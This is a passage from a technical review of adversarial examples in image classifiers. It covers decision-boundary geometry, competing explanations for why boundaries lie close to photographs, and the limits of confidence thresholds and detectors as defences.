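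In the ordinary sense, the region always has all 3,072 dimensions, because scores vary continuously and so any input with more than 50 per cent confidence in "cat" has a small ball of such inputs around it. The effective dimension instead measures how much of the view from a typical picture the region takes up. The figure of 3,000 assumes that the changeover point is exact. If half of all 72-dimensional slices hit the region, the inequality guarantees only that w² is at least about 2,390, which is still very large.

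The method does not restrict the search to images close to the starting one or, as Fort and colleagues describe it, to valid pixel values. A high effective dimension therefore shows that a class is easy to reach from almost anywhere, but not that a small change is enough to reach it. Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to noise and other image corruption, so a high dimension does not imply that a network is fragile. The dimension also rose with the amount of training data and fell when the training labels were shuffled at random.

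### Places where several classes tie

The same search can look for ties if the target is changed from 100 per cent "cat" to 50 per cent each for cat and dog, a third each for three classes, or 10 per cent each for all ten. Cross-entropy with the target detects a tie. For two classes, it is 0.69 at an exact tie, 1.20 at 90 against 10 per cent, and 2.31 at 99 against 1. Adding up the probabilities of the chosen classes would not detect a tie, because 99 and 1 per cent have the same sum as 50 and 50.

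Fort and colleagues ran this search for several sets of classes, including all ten together. The results varied little between random slices of the same size. A second network, trained from a new random start, needed slices of similar size to reach ties among two, three and four classes. Low-confidence places thus seem to be a stable feature of how these networks divide the space rather than an accident of one training run.

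Counting equations gives an estimate of how many dimensions the sets of tied inputs could have. A tie among k classes requires k − 1 logit gaps to be zero, and each equation normally removes one dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if the equations have solutions, exact two-way ties form a set of 3,071 dimensions, three-way ties a set of 3,070 and ten-way ties a set of 3,063. Even an input to which the network gives 10 per cent for every class can therefore have an enormous number of nearby inputs with the same scores. The count does not show whether any of these tied inputs lie close to a photograph.

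A minimum-distance attack should nearly always stop where two classes tie, because ties among three or more classes occur only along the edges where boundaries meet. Burfitt and colleagues use the same argument to justify ignoring those edges when they measure boundaries. An attack can still stop close to an edge, where a third class has a noticeable share of the probability.

On CIFAR-10, a top score of 17 per cent means that at least six classes share the probability, since five classes at 17 per cent would add up to only 85 per cent. The attack has moved the image to a region where many logits are similar. This region differs from one with a near-tie between two classes, with the winner at 51 per cent, though both may be the same distance from the original photograph.

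### Whether a region is all in one piece

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples sit in small regions cut off from the main region of the wrong class. Using CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, they searched for paths between pairs of inputs with the same label that stay inside that label's region. Their program first checks the straight line between the two inputs. If the line leaves the region, the program takes the midpoint, makes the smallest change that restores the label, and repeats the process on each half.

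They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary pictures, an ordinary picture and an adversarial example, and an ordinary picture and random noise altered to receive the same label. The program found a path every time. A picture of a dog altered to be labelled "ostrich" would thus belong to the same region as photographs of ostriches, even though it still looks like a dog.

The program checks a path only at sample points, so it could miss a thin strip of another class. Even with no failures in 1,000 pairs, up to about 0.3 per cent of pairs could be unconnected.

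The regions are also not convex. A blend of two pictures with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, but a blend of five or more usually lost it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that 89 per cent of the straight lines between pairs of correctly labelled test pictures of ships stayed in the "ship" region. Every ship had such a line to at least 220 others, and every pair was connected by some chain of these lines. These figures do not establish the paper's claim that the region is star-shaped, which would require one point with a straight line inside the region to every other point.

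In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network’s Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, Shu, Xi and Kamhoua take nearly the opposite view. They call the boundary "highly fractured" and conjecture that adversarial examples occupy lower-dimensional regions with zero probability. They trained ten copies of a small digit classifier that differed only in their random starting values, then attacked one copy many times using a picture of a 1. From at least 80 successful examples per attack, they worked out a range for each altered pixel, kept the widest ranges, and drew 1,000 new pictures from the box those ranges define.

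The ten networks' error rates differed sharply. In a box built from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacked network mislabelled none of the 1,000 pictures, while another copy mislabelled all of them. In a box from the fast gradient sign method, the attacked network mislabelled 91.5 per cent and the other nine mislabelled none. In a box from a third attack, every network mislabelled between 48 and 97 per cent.

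This is good evidence that the wrong regions lie in different places in separately trained networks, but poor evidence that the regions are thin. The boxes have fewer dimensions than the full space because the method varies only some of the pixels. A network of this type is a continuous function, so if a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score in a small ball around that point, and any ordinary noise has a nonzero probability of landing in that ball. The reported distances are also doubtful, because some exceed 28, the largest possible L2 distance between two 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1.

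Fort and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the disagreement with their own stable results. Two separately trained networks had regions of similar effective dimension, but in a flat cross-section the regions of different networks seemed to point in unrelated directions. When the team averaged the probabilities of several networks, the slice needed to reach a class grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at least for small groups. This is expected if an input has to lie in several independently placed regions at once. So retraining a network may move the weak spots around a picture without much changing their number, and an adversarial example's failure on the retrained copy is not evidence that the copy is safer.

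### Boundary volume and accuracy

Burfitt and colleagues measure the total size of the boundary, which they call its volume. For CIFAR-10, this is a 3,071-dimensional equivalent of surface area. A layer that extends a distance ε on both sides of a flat sheet has a volume of 2ε times the sheet's area, and a classical formula by Weyl applies the same idea to curved surfaces if ε is small enough. The team can therefore estimate the area by drawing 100,000 random points and counting how many are within ε of a boundary.

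To decide whether a point is that close, they apply the fast gradient sign method and check whether the label changes. They report results for small cubes around the training images and around boundary points on the lines between images of different classes.

They trained digit, clothing and CIFAR-10 classifiers with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the boundary volume near the training pictures was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout. In fully connected networks, which ignore the layout of the pixels, the pattern varied with the dataset and the training method.

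According to the paper's summary, boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks. The measurements support a weaker claim, that accurate networks tend to have less boundary near the data, though they may have more elsewhere. The method can also miss boundaries because its sign test fails when the gradient is almost zero. Burfitt and colleagues saw this happen more often far from the data after long training. A very confident network could therefore appear to have less boundary than it does. The results also don't give the distance from any particular image to the boundary, so a network with little boundary overall may still have some very close to a given image.

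### How two-dimensional plots mislead

Many papers illustrate decision regions with a coloured map, usually a flat cross-section of the input space. To make one, researchers pick two directions, change the image along both, and colour each point by the label the classifier gives it. The map shows those labels accurately, but it covers only two dimensions of a space that has 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image and 150,528 for a 224×224 one, and the choice of directions largely determines what you see.

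The same image can appear close to a decision boundary on a two-dimensional map with one adversarial axis and far from any boundary on a map with two random axes, and both maps can be accurate. On CIFAR-10, the nearest crossing of a flat boundary in a random plane is typically about 39 times as far from the image as the nearest crossing in any direction.

A cross-section can also make a connected region look like separate pieces, just as a cut across the two arms of a horseshoe shows two patches of metal. Fawzi and colleagues show a cross-section in which the straight line between two images with the same label passes through four other regions, although a path outside the cross-section joins the images without leaving their own region. Because a cross-section shows only part of each region, its coloured areas are no guide to the regions' relative sizes in the full space.

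Other maps are projections, which reduce all the dimensions to two. Paiton and colleagues note that projections can put distant pictures at the same spot, that they distort distances, and that a point on the map can't be traced back to a single picture. A gap between the "cat" and "dog" clusters in such a map is therefore not evidence of a wide margin between cats and dogs.

A cross-section is easier to judge if its caption gives the method for choosing the two directions, the L2 length of one unit on each axis, and the parts of the map that fall outside the valid pixel range. It also helps to show at least two maps of the same image at the same scale, one through the adversarial direction and one through random directions.

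## Weighing the explanations of why boundaries lie so close

In ordinary networks, attacks find a boundary close to almost every photograph, and researchers still disagree about why. A winning score of 51 per cent does not help to choose between the seven main explanations, because an attack that stops at a boundary produces nearly tied scores whatever put the boundary there. The explanations differ on how the scores change past the boundary and on what would move the boundary further from the photograph.

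### Isolated pockets

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to nearly every picture, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It labels positive irrational and negative rational numbers "plus", and all other numbers "minus". A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any test on random numbers, even though every number has mislabelled rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

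A neural network can't do exactly this, because a wrong class that scores strictly highest at one point also scores highest in a small ball around it. Tanay and Griffin also object that nobody has explained why training would create such pockets. Szegedy and colleagues pointed only to the strong non-linearity of deep networks.

He et al. found that, on CIFAR-10, slightly larger changes led deeper into the wrong region. If the pockets were small and isolated, confidence in the wrong class would rise briefly and then fall as an attack continued in the same direction, and the original label would soon return. Fawzi et al. also connected adversarial examples to ordinary images of the wrong class without leaving that class's region.

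*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* concludes that its measurements contradict the isolated-pocket account, since the boundary stayed close across large continuous subspaces. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a boundary can be close in 50 directions without the regions behind it being connected. Together with the path searches, though, the result leaves little support for the pocket account beyond the low probability of hitting an adversarial example by chance, which the other accounts can explain too.

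### Local linearity and the objection to it

Goodfellow and co-authors proposed nearly the reverse in 2014, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so many tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the logits. Their account explains why a single step along the gradient can cause a misclassification, and why confidence often keeps rising after the label has changed.

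Tanay and Griffin reply that the number of pixels can't be the cause. Adding pixels increases both the effect of the attack and the score it has to overcome, so the ratio between them need not change. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on 28-by-28-pixel pictures and then on copies enlarged to 200 by 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling the classifier on 99 per cent of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small pictures and 31 on the large ones. Averaged over the pixels, both changes are about 0.16 of the range from black to white, although the large pictures have 51 times as many pixels.

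The experiment is a fair test of the claim that more pixels always make a classifier more vulnerable to attack. It is weaker evidence about real photographs, because enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any new information. In a detailed photograph, many contributions to a logit cancel each other, while an attacker can make every change move the logit in the same direction.

A second example shows that a linear classifier need not be vulnerable, so linearity by itself doesn't predict which problems will have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of pictures. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. Moving a picture straight to the boundary turned its right half grey, and a person would also place that picture between the two classes.

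### Boundaries that run alongside the data

Tanay and Griffin suggest instead that the boundary tilts towards the data. Photographs vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others, so a boundary can tilt far along a direction of little variation without changing many labels.

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates two classes and one millionth in another direction. Tilting a linear boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of the data. But a typical picture's distance to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the angle, from 0.99 to 0.16 of its untilted value. The classifier's accuracy stays almost the same, while an attack needs a change less than a sixth as large.

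Overfitting can cause such a tilt. On the 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin measured the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle grew from about 4 to 83 degrees as they relaxed the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier simple. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. They also replaced 5 per cent of the half-black and half-white pictures with pure noise. A classifier forced to fit all of these pictures tilted sharply. Barely visible, noise-like changes could then fool it, although it was still linear.

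This account and the local linear account both imply that confidence should rise quickly beyond the boundary, so a steep confidence curve isn't evidence for one over the other.

A flat tilted boundary can't fully explain why boundaries lie so close in deep networks, because theirs are close in too many mutually perpendicular directions. The proposed remedy is regularisation, but Li and colleagues found that strengthening weight decay, a common form of it, had no conclusive effect on accuracy under attack.

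The dimpled manifold account, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, allows the boundary to bend. According to this account, photographs lie on a thin curved sheet within pixel space. Training brings the boundary close to the whole sheet, then adds shallow dimples that put each photograph on the correct side. The shortest path from a photograph to the boundary therefore runs perpendicular to the sheet, a direction in which natural photographs hardly vary. The network has to separate the classes over a very short distance, so its confidence should rise steeply.

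Studies find that boundaries in standard networks mostly curve around pictures, which fits the dimple explanation better than the flat tilt explanation. The shared sensitive directions that Fawzi and colleagues describe fit both explanations, because adversarial changes lie mostly along those directions and the differences between photographs do not. The main difficulty for the dimple explanation is an experiment that suggests adversarial changes contain information about the wrong class.

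### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely partly on patterns that people don't notice. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, do predict the label in ordinary photographs, but a small change to the image can overturn them. On this account, an attack that turns "dog" into "cat" would work by adding patterns that are common in photographs of cats.

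Their best-known experiment tests this by relabelling attacked pictures:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until a network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this throughout the training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

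The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person, yet the new network learned to label ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance. If the alterations meant nothing outside the network they were designed to fool, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

The dimpled account doesn't easily explain this result, because moving a dog a short way off the sheet of natural pictures should teach a network nothing about cats. But the experiment doesn't show what the useful patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest a different interpretation, in which an attack activates an interfering mixture of parts of the network that are useful on ordinary pictures, and training on the mixture teaches the new network something about each part.

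### Ordinary error under noise

In 2019, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of test error in noise. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. The noise has an L2 length of about 5.5, but its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If a flat boundary causes errors on 1 per cent of the noisy copies, it must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the original picture. Even a 1 per cent error rate under this noise therefore implies that a change about one twenty-fourth as long as the noise can alter the label.

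This gives the distance to the boundary, but it doesn't explain the errors under noise or predict the classifier's confidence on the far side.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, provide a check on the geometry. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, attacked the pictures, and then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable picture, each up to ten times as large as the change the attack made. If the boundary were flat, only about one picture in 33,000 should have changed label in any of the tries. For the median pair of classes, about 41 per cent of the vulnerable pictures did. For two ImageNet networks with many more input dimensions, the figures were 2.5 and 1.4 per cent.

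Either the boundaries bend around the pictures or the attacks missed closer boundaries. In both cases, noise crosses real boundaries more often than the calculation for flat boundaries predicts, though still rarely on ImageNet. Sutton and colleagues also trained networks with noise on CIFAR-10, but even large amounts did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability and lowered accuracy considerably. This result counts against noise as a remedy without weakening the link between noise errors and distance.

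Better accuracy alone can't solve the problem either. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) compare a two-class classifier with the best possible one on unattacked inputs. They add two quantities: the classifier's excess error without an attack, and the share of inputs with a boundary within the attacker's reach. Its excess error under attack is always between half this sum and the full sum. If the two quantities are 2 and 30 per cent, the excess error under attack is between 16 and 32 per cent.

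Some of this added error may be unavoidable. If the other class really is more likely in a small region, a classifier can ignore the region and make errors there, or it can draw a boundary around it and leave every input near that boundary exposed to attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case some added error remains even when the data distribution is known exactly. In one setting of their theory, it shrinks only as the attack radius to the power 0.75, so an attack with a tenth of the radius still adds more than a sixth as much error.

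The theory assumes that inputs fill the whole space, which photographs don't. It also places the unavoidable boundaries where the right answer is close to uncertain. So it doesn't explain why a boundary should pass so close to a photograph that clearly shows a dog.

### Superposition

The newest explanation concerns how a network represents features. A feature, in this research, is a property that a layer represents as a direction among its internal values. A layer with 512 values can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, calculates 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 values.

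When feature directions overlap, activating one feature slightly raises or lowers the readings of others. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the effect is small, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial models that compress 100 known features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. Models that packed in more features were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the test. Adversarial training made the models pack in fewer. In ResNet-18, where the features are unknown, they used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that estimate the features in a layer. The activations of robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which suggests that their features overlap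 less.

Attacked pictures also activated more of the estimated features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method, which also fools ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot vary the amount of superposition in a real network, so they can't measure how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

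Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work with classes instead of unknown features, because the last layer's weights show directly how the classes overlap. For a linear network, they derive the most efficient attack from class j to class k:

δ is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Here W is the matrix that turns the input into internal values, and w_j and w_k are the last layer's weights for the two logits. On artificial data, PGD attacks matched this direction with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is a useful check, but it isn't evidence for superposition, since the formula holds for any linear network of this form. The more relevant test used a network with as many internal values as classes. The classes no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

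Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the logit for horse and raised the logit for ship. The researchers used the last layer's weights to predict such side effects on the eight classes not involved in the attack. Their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.89 when the narrow layer had two values, and at 0.16 when it had ten.

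Part of that trend is built in, because with only two internal values, any change that favours car over truck leaves little room to vary its effect on the other eight classes. A more serious problem, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is that the transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If overlap between classes in the last layer were the main cause, a wider layer should have raised it. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

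Shi and colleagues also describe work by Bereska and co-authors, who estimate the number of features differently and find that it can increase as a network becomes more robust. Shi and colleagues conclude that the controlled examples link overlap to vulnerability, but that nobody has shown the link is necessary or common in deep networks. Stevinson and colleagues likewise claim only that superposition is sufficient.

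An attack's side effects on other classes are a plausible source of spread-out outputs, though none of these studies measured confidence. If an attack on a truck image raises the scores for both car and ship, some of the probability goes to ship, and the classifier may choose car with only modest confidence.

### Which accounts compete

Most of the original papers say little about how confidence changes beyond the boundary, so the table's middle column gives the change we would expect from each account's mechanism.

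| Account | Confidence beyond the boundary | Standing after the boundary measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pockets | rises briefly, then the original label returns | badly damaged |
| Local linearity | keeps rising | survives close to a picture, but not as a description of the whole network |
| Tilted boundary | keeps rising, steeply if the tilt is large | survives if the boundary also bends |
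| Dimpled manifold | rises steeply | fits the curvature |
| Features people do not use | rises as the attack adds the wrong class's patterns | compatible, but not tested |
| Error under noise | no prediction | compatible |
| Superposition | rises, while unrelated classes also move | compatible, but not tested |

The pocket account conflicts with the linear one because it attributes the closeness to irregular boundaries rather than regular ones. The tilting and dimple accounts also conflict, since they describe the boundary's shape differently. The noise account is compatible with both of these, because any boundary close enough to cause errors under noise will also be within an attacker's reach.

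The linearity and superposition explanations mostly describe the same fact at different levels. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and use superposition to explain which directions are sensitive. The non-robust features and superposition explanations may also be compatible, since the first describes patterns in the data and the second describes how a network stores them.

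In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect these two using artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested. Ordinary models dropped none at two of those settings.

The experiment's design made this neat result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's budget was about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi also limited the experiment to settings where adversarial training consistently removed more features. The models reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them, so the weak features are only loosely comparable to the patterns in photographs.

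The two accounts still differ in how they explain an attack towards "teapot". If brittle patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, the attack adds something that real teapots have, whereas if overlap causes it, the attack can raise the teapot logit by activating features unrelated to teapots.

### Whether the evidence for the wrong class is real

A score of 22 per cent for "teapot" may mean that the network has detected something teapot-like in a picture of a dog. The relabelled-data experiment gives this reading some support, since small alterations towards a class can teach another network about that class.

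But a class can also become the top prediction without gaining any evidence, if the true class's logit falls far enough. The table compares two attacks on the same photograph. It assumes 1,000 classes and, for simplicity, keeps the logits of the 998 classes other than dog and teapot at 0.

| | Original | Dog falls and teapot rises | Only dog falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Teapot logit | 3 | 6 | 3 |
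| Dog probability | 95.6% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Teapot probability | 0.09% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Each other class | 0.004% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| Teapot divided by another class | 20 | 403 | 20 |

Both attacks end in a tie between dog and teapot, and one more tiny step would make teapot the top prediction. In the last column, teapot's probability has risen 22-fold although its logit hasn't changed.

A higher winning score isn't enough to decide between the explanations. If teapot starts well ahead of every class except dog, it can reach a high score just because dog's score falls. This is a practical concern for the one-pixel attack on AlexNet, because its search rewarded only a lower probability for the true class.

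The change in each logit is more informative, but it needs a reference point, since all the logits can shift together without changing any probability. An analyst should therefore subtract the average logit of the unrelated classes, both before and after the attack:

change in evidence for teapot = (teapot − average of unrelated classes) after the attack − the same difference before it

This gives 3 for the first attack and 0 for the second. Someone with only the probabilities can use their natural logarithms instead of the logits and get the same answer. The same calculation for dog shows that its fall contributed 4 of the 7 units needed for the tie in the first attack and all 7 in the second.

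A result near zero is good evidence that the attack added nothing specific to teapot. A clear rise shows that the change counts towards "teapot" in this network, but not that it resembles anything in photographs of teapots. Repeating the calculation with the same altered picture on separately trained networks can test whether the effect is specific to the first network. If teapot rises in none of them, it probably is. This may well be the usual outcome, since Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet seldom carried their chosen class over to another network.

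A rise in several networks would be stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't prove that the pattern is characteristic of teapots. In the artificial experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, 98 per cent of attacks transferred between networks when correlations in the training data led the networks to arrange their classes in the same way. Each input value was evidence for only one class, and the attacks worked partly by changing the evidence for classes other than the original and the target.

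## Deciding whether a confidence threshold can flag attacked images

Someone running a classifier seldom has the original of a suspicious image or knows how anyone altered it, but they do have the confidence scores. They can set a threshold and reject any image that scores below it, or send that image to a person for review. This works against attacks that stop at the decision boundary, but on an ordinary network it gives almost no protection against attacks that continue past it.

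### Thresholding the top score

The standard version of this rule comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used the largest softmax probability to separate a network's correct answers from its ordinary mistakes. The detection score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

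| Data | Error rate | Detection score | Mean confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

The wrong answers had high confidence, but the right answers usually had higher confidence, so ranking answers by confidence is useful even though the percentages are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper, so these results are not evidence about attacks.

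A confidence threshold catches minimum-distance attacks because a small gap between the top two logits limits the confidence of the predicted class. A threshold of 60 per cent flags every image whose top two logits differ by less than ln(1.5), or about 0.41, and most minimum-distance attacks leave a gap well below that.

A threshold on the logit margin catches the same near-ties as a confidence threshold, but it doesn't flag outputs where one class clearly leads and the remaining probability is spread over many others. This difference matters most on ImageNet. Both thresholds are valid only at the temperature for which the developer chose them.

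### False alarms when attacks are rare

A threshold that catches most attacks can still flag mostly clean pictures if clean pictures vastly outnumber attacked ones. In a hypothetical case where one picture in 1,000 has been attacked, a threshold that flags 95 per cent of attacked pictures and 8 per cent of clean ones would flag about 84 clean pictures for every attacked one.

| | Pictures | Flagged |
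|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 7,992 |
| Total | 100,000 | 8,087 |

Of the 8,087 flags, 95 are correct, or about 1.2 per cent. A reviewer would have to check about 85 flagged pictures to find one attack. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8 to about 0.1 per cent with no loss of detection. If one picture in ten were attacked, 57 per cent of the flags would be correct at the original threshold.

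The same effect appears in Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 results. The detection score was 93 per cent, but only about 43 per cent of flagged pictures, averaged over thresholds, were real errors, because only 5 per cent of all answers were wrong. Some false alarms about attacks are still useful, since the classifier may have misclassified the picture without an attack. An operator who wants to catch errors of any origin may accept a rule that would be useless for detecting attacks.

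### Attackers who go past the boundary

A threshold tuned on attacked images whose top two classes nearly tie depends on how far past the decision boundary those attacks stopped. An attacker who accepts a larger change can move the image further into the wrong region, where an ordinary network's confidence soon matches or exceeds its confidence in clean images. Raising the threshold then flags clean images faster than it catches attacked ones.

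Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, tested confidence thresholds on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Their attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.010, about two and a half grey levels, to maximise the network's confidence in any wrong class. With no threshold, it succeeded on 99.3 per cent of images. Rejecting images below 90 per cent confidence reduced this to 99.1 per cent. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent reduced it to 98.9 per cent, but also rejected 7.4 per cent of the clean images that the network had labelled correctly.

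Attacked images can even receive higher confidence than clean ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh used PGD with a budget of 2/255 and found that confidence separated clean from attacked images with a detection score of only 37 per cent, meaning that a random attacked image had higher confidence than a random clean one about 63 per cent of the time. Flagging high-confidence images instead would not work for long, because an attacker could stop the attack before confidence rose that high.

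Kalita and Singh also tested whether a label and its confidence stay stable under six mild changes, including a slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression. This check reached 83 per cent on the same attacks. An attacker who knew about the check could still evade it, but with a much lower success rate. The check did worse than the top score on ordinary errors in clean pictures, in every family of models.

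Detectors have a long record of failing in this way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, surveys ten detection methods and shows how to bypass them. It concludes that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that both gets the wrong label and evades detection. A test on a fixed set of attacked images doesn't account for this, so the measured miss rate may be far too low.

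### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that, if computation is unlimited, a detector that works against changes to an image up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that labels images correctly under changes up to half that size. Noticing that an image is suspicious can therefore be easier than labeling it correctly by at most a factor of two in the size of the change.

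Suppose a detector labels a clean picture correctly and, for every change up to size ε, either gives the right label or refuses. It can then serve as part of a classifier that never refuses:

1. Run the detector on the picture received. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of the one received for any that it accepts, and return that label.

This classifier is right for every change up to ε/2. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts the original. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

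Conversely, a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 becomes a detector for changes up to ε if it refuses to classify every picture within ε/2 of one it would label differently. This lowers accuracy on clean pictures somewhat, because the detector also refuses those close to a boundary.

The proof works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. L2, L-infinity and the number of changed pixels qualify, but the size of a contiguous patch does not. The definition also counts every refused clean picture as an error. A neural network cannot feasibly search all nearby pictures, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector that does better than any practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this helps detectors much, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation.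 He considers this inference reasonable but not proven.

The theorem is most useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75 per cent against L2 changes of 2.9, while the best classifier he knew of reached 30 per cent at half that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. A certified detector reached 37 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39 per cent at 4/255.

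Anyone can apply this check with a simple lower limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean errors − false alarms − missed attacks

If the classifier behind the hypothetical threshold mislabels 5 per cent of clean images, the limit is 100 − 5 − 8 − 5, or 82 per cent. If the threshold's developer claimed these rates on CIFAR-10 against every attack up to 8/255, that would imply that a classifier exists with 82 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79 per cent at 4/255.

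### What adversarial training does for the threshold

Thresholds do better on robust models, and Wu and colleagues give a short proof of why. Suppose that somewhere within the attacker's reach, a wrong class has confidence p. The right class then has at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy loss at that point is at least −ln(1 − p). Adversarial training tries to lower the worst such loss around each picture. If this worst loss averages A over all pictures, then

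share of pictures with such a point nearby ≤ A / (−ln(1 − p))

With A = 0.5, at most 22 per cent of pictures can have a wrong label within reach at 90 per cent confidence, and at most 11 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The limit for wrong labels at any confidence is 72 per cent. Adversarial training can therefore leave many uncertain errors while removing most of the confident ones.

For each of 300 CIFAR-10 pictures, Wu and colleagues searched for a change of up to 0.03 per value that produced a wrong label with at least 90 per cent confidence. They found one for 277 pictures on the ordinary network and for 26 on an adversarially trained network. They then attacked 1,000 pictures that the adversarially trained network labelled correctly. The table gives the share for which the attack produced a wrong label that the threshold accepted.

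| Largest change per value | No threshold | Refuse below 90% | Refuse below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

The threshold defends against small changes to an image. However, the 99 per cent threshold also rejects about a quarter of clean images, and the benefit shrinks as the change approaches 0.03, close to the limit used in training.

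Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the refused pictures. Their program searches the neighbourhood of a picture for the point with the highest confidence and returns the label found there, in the hope that a confident region of the right class is close by. They attacked 1,000 pictures towards each of the nine wrong classes, with both the changes and the searches limited to 0.010. Of the 9,000 altered pictures, 352 had a wrong label. The search corrected 94 of these but mislabelled 27 that had been right, leaving 285 errors. The gain is modest, and an attacker who took the search into account might do better, since this attack aimed only at the network's confidence.

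### Training confidence to fall away from the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele build the threshold into the training itself in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Half of each training batch consists of clean pictures with their normal labels. The other half consists of attacked pictures, made to have as much confidence as possible in a wrong class. For these, the network learns to spread its probability more evenly the further the picture has moved:

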